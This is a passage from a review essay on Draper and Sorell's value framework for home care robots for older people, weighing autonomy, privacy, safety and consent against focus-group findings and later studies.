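Participants in every kind of group valued privacy, but the older people had few objections to health professionals seeing the robot's data. One, quoted in the Sydney paper, saw no point in having the robot if it didn't tell Marie's nurse what she was doing. The older people were more divided about sharing data with relatives. A Dutch participant asked why anyone should tell Louis's daughters-in-law about his health when his doctor already knew. A British participant thought they were entitled to know about his safety but not about anything too personal. Draper and Sorell suggest that participants were applying the norms of medical confidentiality.

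Jenkins and Draper were surprised that older people were the group most open to monitoring, since they would be the ones monitored. Some disagreed, including one who called constant recording unethical. Jenkins and Draper also see a risk in keeping relatives out. A daughter who used to notice how often her mother got up may feel ranked below the robot, and so may do less for her mother.

Formal carers feared that the robot would watch them too. One in the Netherlands imagined a machine that someone could program "to turn against me", and carers worried that surveillance would interfere with their work. Draper and colleagues reply that surveillance might equally raise standards and protect vulnerable people from bad care, so carers should not be allowed to object on this ground. Draper and Sorell cite a British survey that gives some reason for concern about bad care. In it, 2.6% of people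 aged 66 and over living in private households reported mistreatment by a relative, close friend or care worker in the past year.

They accept that filming care can intrude on the older person, particularly when it captures nudity or private conversation. Recording would therefore almost always need that person's consent, except where someone suspects both poor care and intimidation. They also expect carers to resent the robot unless employers use its recordings to improve working conditions.

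Draper and Sorell are more protective of older people who mislead their carers, such as Marie, who misleads her nurse. One Dutch formal carer liked that patients "cannot cheat" when a robot sends their measurements straight to the doctor. Draper and Sorell say that clinicians should not use the robot to check a patient's honesty without her consent. They argue that other patients are free to be untruthful about their pills, drinking or diet, and that someone who needs a robot should not lose that freedom. They would make an exception if someone missed so much medication that it became dangerous, as they would for a serious fall.

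Draper and Sorell give autonomy more weight on this point than some of the older participants did, including the one who wanted the robot to report to Marie's nurse. A British formal carer suggested a compromise in which Marie and the nurse would look at the record together. That would meet Draper and Sorell's condition if Marie agreed to it.

### Company

Older people and informal carers talked about social connectedness more than formal carers did. They valued neighbours for their company and for noticing when someone hasn't opened the shutters. Some participants distinguished being alone from being lonely. One in Birmingham knew three people in their nineties, two outgoing and one who never went out, and said they had been like that all their lives. Participants still generally favoured some coaxing, as they had for Frank.

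Many older participants did not see online friendships as a substitute for real ones. A French informal carer was puzzled to find this attitude in his own group. He said that nobody calls a telephone conversation "virtual", and that a screen at least lets you see the other person.

Many were also sceptical that the robot itself could be company. A Dutch participant who had spent her days alone for over eight years said that a robot could not fill that hole. Jenkins and Draper argue that the robot's role as a safety monitor should take priority over companionship, partly because reviews had found only weak evidence that companion robots help. The two roles can also conflict, since a user who knows the robot reports to her nurse may not trust it as a companion. Jenkins and Draper suggest letting older people decide in advance what happens to their information, and having carers consult it only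 when the older person is present.

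## Did the answers change the framework?

The answers changed the framework only slightly. Draper and Sorell concluded in the main article that the six values needed no significant addition or revision, because participants had recognised all of them and had not clearly raised a new one. They thought the framework mainly needed a way to put its emphasis on autonomy into practice, and most of their proposals concern how a robot should come into someone's home. They conceded that safety might matter more than they had supposed.

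### Who decides what counts as an emergency?

The concession on safety is more about who judges the harm than about whether harm can override the user's wishes. Sorell and Draper already accepted in their 2014 paper that serious harm could do so, but they also suggested that users might have to decide for themselves what counts as an emergency. In some telecare schemes, sensors in the home are linked to a remote centre, where staff decide when to send help. Sorell and Draper asked why a competent person should not make that decision herself, as she does with a wearable alarm. A sensor could warn her that the bath was overflowing and leave her to call someone if she couldn't cope. On this view, a fall that the user feels able to deal with need not be an emergency.

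Participants allowed Louis much less say. He could delay the robot's call after a fall but not prevent it. Draper and Sorell accept this kind of default in the main article, and add that the user and the provider could agree beforehand on what counts as a genuine emergency. Louis would then still have some influence, but he would use it before the robot arrived rather than after a fall.

Draper and Sorell were wary of some of the support for safety. Participants worried about replacing human judgement with programming, though they did not think the robot itself was dangerous. Some of their concerns were "highly paternalistic", which Draper and Sorell thought might reflect general attitudes to older people. Prejudice would be a poor reason to revise an ethical ranking, but the older participants also wanted the alert, and the hours Louis spent on the floor are a good reason to have one.

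The main article also gives more weight to carers' interests than Sorell and Draper did in 2014, when they mostly put the burden of proof on carers. They now say that informal carers' interests should play some part in negotiations over installing a robot, unless the robot can do everything those carers do. They argue that anyone who depends on other people's goodwill, at any age, should avoid calling on it unnecessarily. They don't present this as a revision, but it partly answers the objection that their framework was too individualistic.

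### Three definitions that changed

Draper and Sorell also define three of the values differently in the two papers, without commenting on the differences.

| Value | 2014 paper | Main article |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | Having the means to realise one's goals and choices, or access to such means | A process of acquiring or regaining abilities needed in daily life |
| Safety | Being readily able to avoid pain or harm | Insulation from sources of harm, through one's own choices or other people's intervention |
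| Privacy | Being able to pursue one's goals unobserved | Restricted access to information about oneself |

The new definition of enablement fits the way Draper and Sorell were already using the word. By the 2014 definition, a robot that fetches Marie's water enables her, because it gives her the means to get what she wants. But the 2014 paper discusses enablement in terms of rehabilitation, where the problem is that people may not want to do things for themselves.

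The change to safety matters more for the ranking. The 2014 definition treated safety as an ability of the user, which made it similar to autonomy. Under the later definition, other people can make the user safe whether or not she agrees. An alarm that Louis cannot switch off adds little to his safety under the 2014 definition but a good deal under the later one. The new wording makes safety and autonomy seem more in conflict, but it can't explain what participants said about Louis, since they discussed the stories without seeing the framework.

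On privacy, Draper and Sorell shift their emphasis from being watched to who gets the information. This helps them argue that a robot that sees everything may invade privacy less than a human carer who visits occasionally. A carer who finds an unexpected person in the householder's bed will understand what she sees and may have to decide what to tell the family, whereas a robot isn't curious and doesn't judge. Draper and Sorell also defend a robot that checks whether its user has taken her tablets before reminding her. It collects more information than an alarm clock, but it gives her a chance to remember for herself, and her privacy is intact if nobody else sees the data.

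The 2014 definition, unlike this argument, accounts for the fact that people may dislike being watched no matter who sees the recording. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (2026) reviews qualitative studies of people much like ACCOMPANY's intended users. In those studies, monitoring made older adults feel protected, especially against falls, but some also felt watched and felt that this violated their personal space. Sorell and Draper had given a reason to take that feeling seriously: people who are unobserved can find out their limits and plan around them.

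Sorell and Draper (2017) returned to the subject in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, a short commentary on five principles of robot ethics that came out of a retreat sponsored by British research councils. They point out that legal and philosophical understandings of privacy compete, and that the principles on privacy and safety are in tension. They argue that some of the difficulties arise because the user's autonomy can be an aim of a care robot's design.

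### An agreement before the robot arrives

Draper and Sorell's main practical proposal is an agreement between the older person and whoever provides the robot, such as a council, housing or health authority. The provider should ideally meet each person face to face and tailor the agreement to her. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The provider explains what the robot can do and why it is offering one. Draper and Sorell assume that one purpose is to promote autonomous and independent living.
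2. The provider asks the older person which of the robot's functions might be useful to her.
3. The provider tells her that she may refuse to cooperate with the robot, or stop cooperating later.
4. She tries living with the robot. She might also try living without it again, to learn what she would lose.
5. She decides who may see the robot's data. She should normally be able to veto sharing with the provider, with professional carers or with relatives, either as whole groups or as individuals.
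6. If she repeatedly breaks the agreement, the provider arranges an interview about removing the robot, where she can see and discuss the evidence.

The interview can end without the robot being removed. The user may decide to cooperate or reconsider whether living alone still suits her, or the discussion may reveal a fault in the original agreement. Removal can also be a sign of success. In the London paper, Draper and colleagues compare it to returning crutches once a broken leg has healed. But they note that a user who wants to keep the robot has a reason not to recover too quickly.

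Draper and Sorell suggest that the options to refuse or withdraw might begin only after the trial period, so that the user finds out what living with the robot is like. This is awkward in a procedure meant to protect autonomy, because she would be least free to refuse when the robot was newest to her. She would at least need to consent to the trial separately and know when it ended.

Draper and Sorell are also unsure whether users should be able to switch off the monitoring. They suggest allowing this for short periods, for example during a very private conversation. But a carer who wanted to hide poor care could then pressure the older person into switching it off. Draper and Sorell leave the question open, noting that the older person might still be no worse off than someone without a robot.

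### Is consent free if the alternative is a care home?

This procedure depends on the older person being free to say no. Draper and colleagues compare the robot to a car that comes with conditions, such as giving the neighbours lifts. A person may dislike giving lifts and still freely choose the car. They argue that someone who puts up with the robot's prompts to keep its other functions has likewise made an autonomous choice.

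The comparison is weaker for someone who would otherwise have to move into a care home, though a grim alternative doesn't by itself make consent invalid. Patients consent to surgery they would die without, and we don't usually think the surgeon has coerced them.

Unlike the surgeon, who did not cause the illness, a council that offers someone a robot may also decide how much human help she gets. If it cuts her home visits and then offers the robot as the only way to avoid a care home, it has helped create the pressure on her to agree. A fair test would be whether she could refuse the robot and still get the human help she would otherwise have had. Draper and Sorell's procedure doesn't include this condition, and without it the right to refuse may do little for the people who most need the robot.

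Sorell and Draper saw no objection to taking back a publicly funded device with a single purpose if nobody was using it properly. They recognised that a robot with many functions is different, because a user who rejects its prompts to walk could also lose the robot that fetches things and gives reminders.

### Lessons for design

Draper and colleagues suggest using several simpler machines instead of one robot with many functions. A user could then send back the device that keeps reminding her to exercise and keep the one that carries her tea. In the main article, Draper and Sorell say that users and relatives may exploit confusion about a multifunction robot's role to play down enablement. For example, Marie can treat her robot as a servant whenever it prompts her to take a walk.

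Draper and Sorell think simpler devices would have a drawback, because they would lack the "presence" that stops a person feeling alone. Their earlier paper suggests that this drawback is smaller than they think here. In it, they said that much simpler robots undoubtedly can have presence, and gave the example of Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to stroking.

Draper and Sorell prefer persuasive robots to persistent ones. This preference follows from the value of autonomy, since a user who gives in only because she is worn down has not changed her mind.

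Draper and Sorell's criticism of "let's do it together" coaxing applies to their own project, ACCOMPANY. According to the London paper, the project tended to treat an older person's reluctance as a sign that she wanted sympathetic company in the task. That may be sensible with a child who won't brush her teeth, but it is infantilising with an adult because it assumes she is timid or stubborn before anyone has asked for her reasons.

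Draper and Sorell go further and suggest that such invitations from a robot might always be patronising, because a robot cannot appreciate the point of the activity. When adults do something hard together, they share an aim, and a robot has none to share. Their claim seems too strong, since a robot that steadies someone on a walk makes a fall less likely whether or not it appreciates the outing. The objection applies better to the wording of the invitation, which designers could change so that the robot offers support without pretending to want a walk.

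### Could the focus groups have overturned the framework?

The study tested the framework's ranking of values better than its list of values, because participants could have sided with the nurse or the relatives in every story. They mostly didn't, and Draper and Sorell reported the exception, which was over Louis's falls. The broad coding of "autonomy" made a favourable result more likely but did not guarantee it.

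The stories and the coding both started from the six values, which made it much harder for the answers to show that the list was inadequate. Draper and Sorell admit that their choice of stories "will almost certainly have biased the results". Stories in which the robot expressed affection or praised its user, for example, might have brought out other values. Draper and Sorell also left out homes where several people share a robot. They call for more qualitative research, followed by quantitative studies to find out how far the results generalise.

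It is also unclear what would have counted as evidence against a value. Independence hardly came up, but Draper and Sorell kept it. Participants also raised several concerns that might have qualified as new values. Formal carers described themselves as a limited resource that they had to share fairly among their clients. Other participants thought that Louis owed his family something in return for their care, or that Nina's cleaners had a right to respect. Fairness, gratitude and respect for workers are not among the six values. Draper and Sorell discuss some of these concerns, but as limits on the older person's choices. Their finding that no new values emerged therefore depends partly on how they classified what people said.

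The stories also begin with the robot already in the home, so participants had little occasion to object to having one at all. In interviews for *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (2025), most carers strongly objected to robots caring for older people, which they saw as a violation of family values. They gave practical reasons, such as malfunctions, but also cited a moral duty to care for one's parents. Their relatives needed more help than ACCOMPANY's intended users, which may have strengthened the objection. Still, a framework drawn up after talking to these carers would probably have included family duty.

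### What have later studies found?

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, come closest to repeating the test. They studied 23 people connected with a Swiss nursing home: residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders. The robot would remind residents of therapy sessions and guide them to the sessions. Interviewees first said in their own words what mattered in each task, then chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards. Zhong and Schmiedel also held two focus groups.

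Zhong and Schmiedel identified 22 values, including eight that were not on the cards, such as collaboration and efficiency. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, with autonomy well behind. People can mention a value often without giving it priority when values conflict, so these counts don't refute Draper and Sorell's ranking. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, while safety was relevant throughout.

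When values did conflict, the answers resembled those of the focus groups. Everyone agreed that the robot should accept a resident's refusal of therapy, although all the groups except the residents wanted it to try some encouragement first. Caregivers were less willing to let residents who could not judge the danger walk back alone, and one said safety came first in such cases. This supports the ranking, including the exception for safety, though only in one nursing home. The study gives less support to the idea that six values are enough. It also suggests that people tend to endorse the values they are shown, since participants chose each of the 14 values on the cards at least once.

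How highly autonomy ranks may also depend on whom researchers ask. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which experts from care services and the robot industry ranked the social benefits of care robots. The experts placed technological innovation near the top and autonomy among the lower items.

Larger surveys show that carers value autonomy, but not that they put it first. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with walking. Caregivers saw greater patient autonomy, less work and lower risk as benefits. They also worried about dependability and wanted human oversight, a concern similar to the focus groups' worry about replacing human judgement. But caregivers did not have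 to choose between autonomy and safety in the survey.

*Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, a survey of 475 students, bears more directly on user control. On a five-point scale, students' agreement averaged 4.0 for the statement that older people should be able to choose which of a robot's functions to use and disable the rest, but only 1.9 for the statement that older people can manage with a robot. Future nurses may therefore support older people's right to control a robot while doubting that they can exercise it.

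Developers seem a long way from offering the veto on data sharing that Draper and Sorell proposed. Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing personalization and privacy*, interviewed 18 developers and researchers who work on robots for older people. The interviewees named 41 types of data that the robots collect or use, including facial recognition, sleep and family visits. Users typically had to accept all the data collection or do without the robot, and older people had no part in designing how it worked. One product manager had a piece of plastic to cover the camera when he kept the robot at home, but the product had no setting for turning off individual functions. Another interviewee said that people who refused to share some of the data were not "a good candidate" for the product.

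This does not show that users care little about privacy or that a veto would be impractical. One researcher told Mannheim and colleagues about a group of older people who at first wanted none of their data to leave the robot. After discussing the advantages, such as keeping their doctor informed, they were willing to share it if they could decide which data went to whom.
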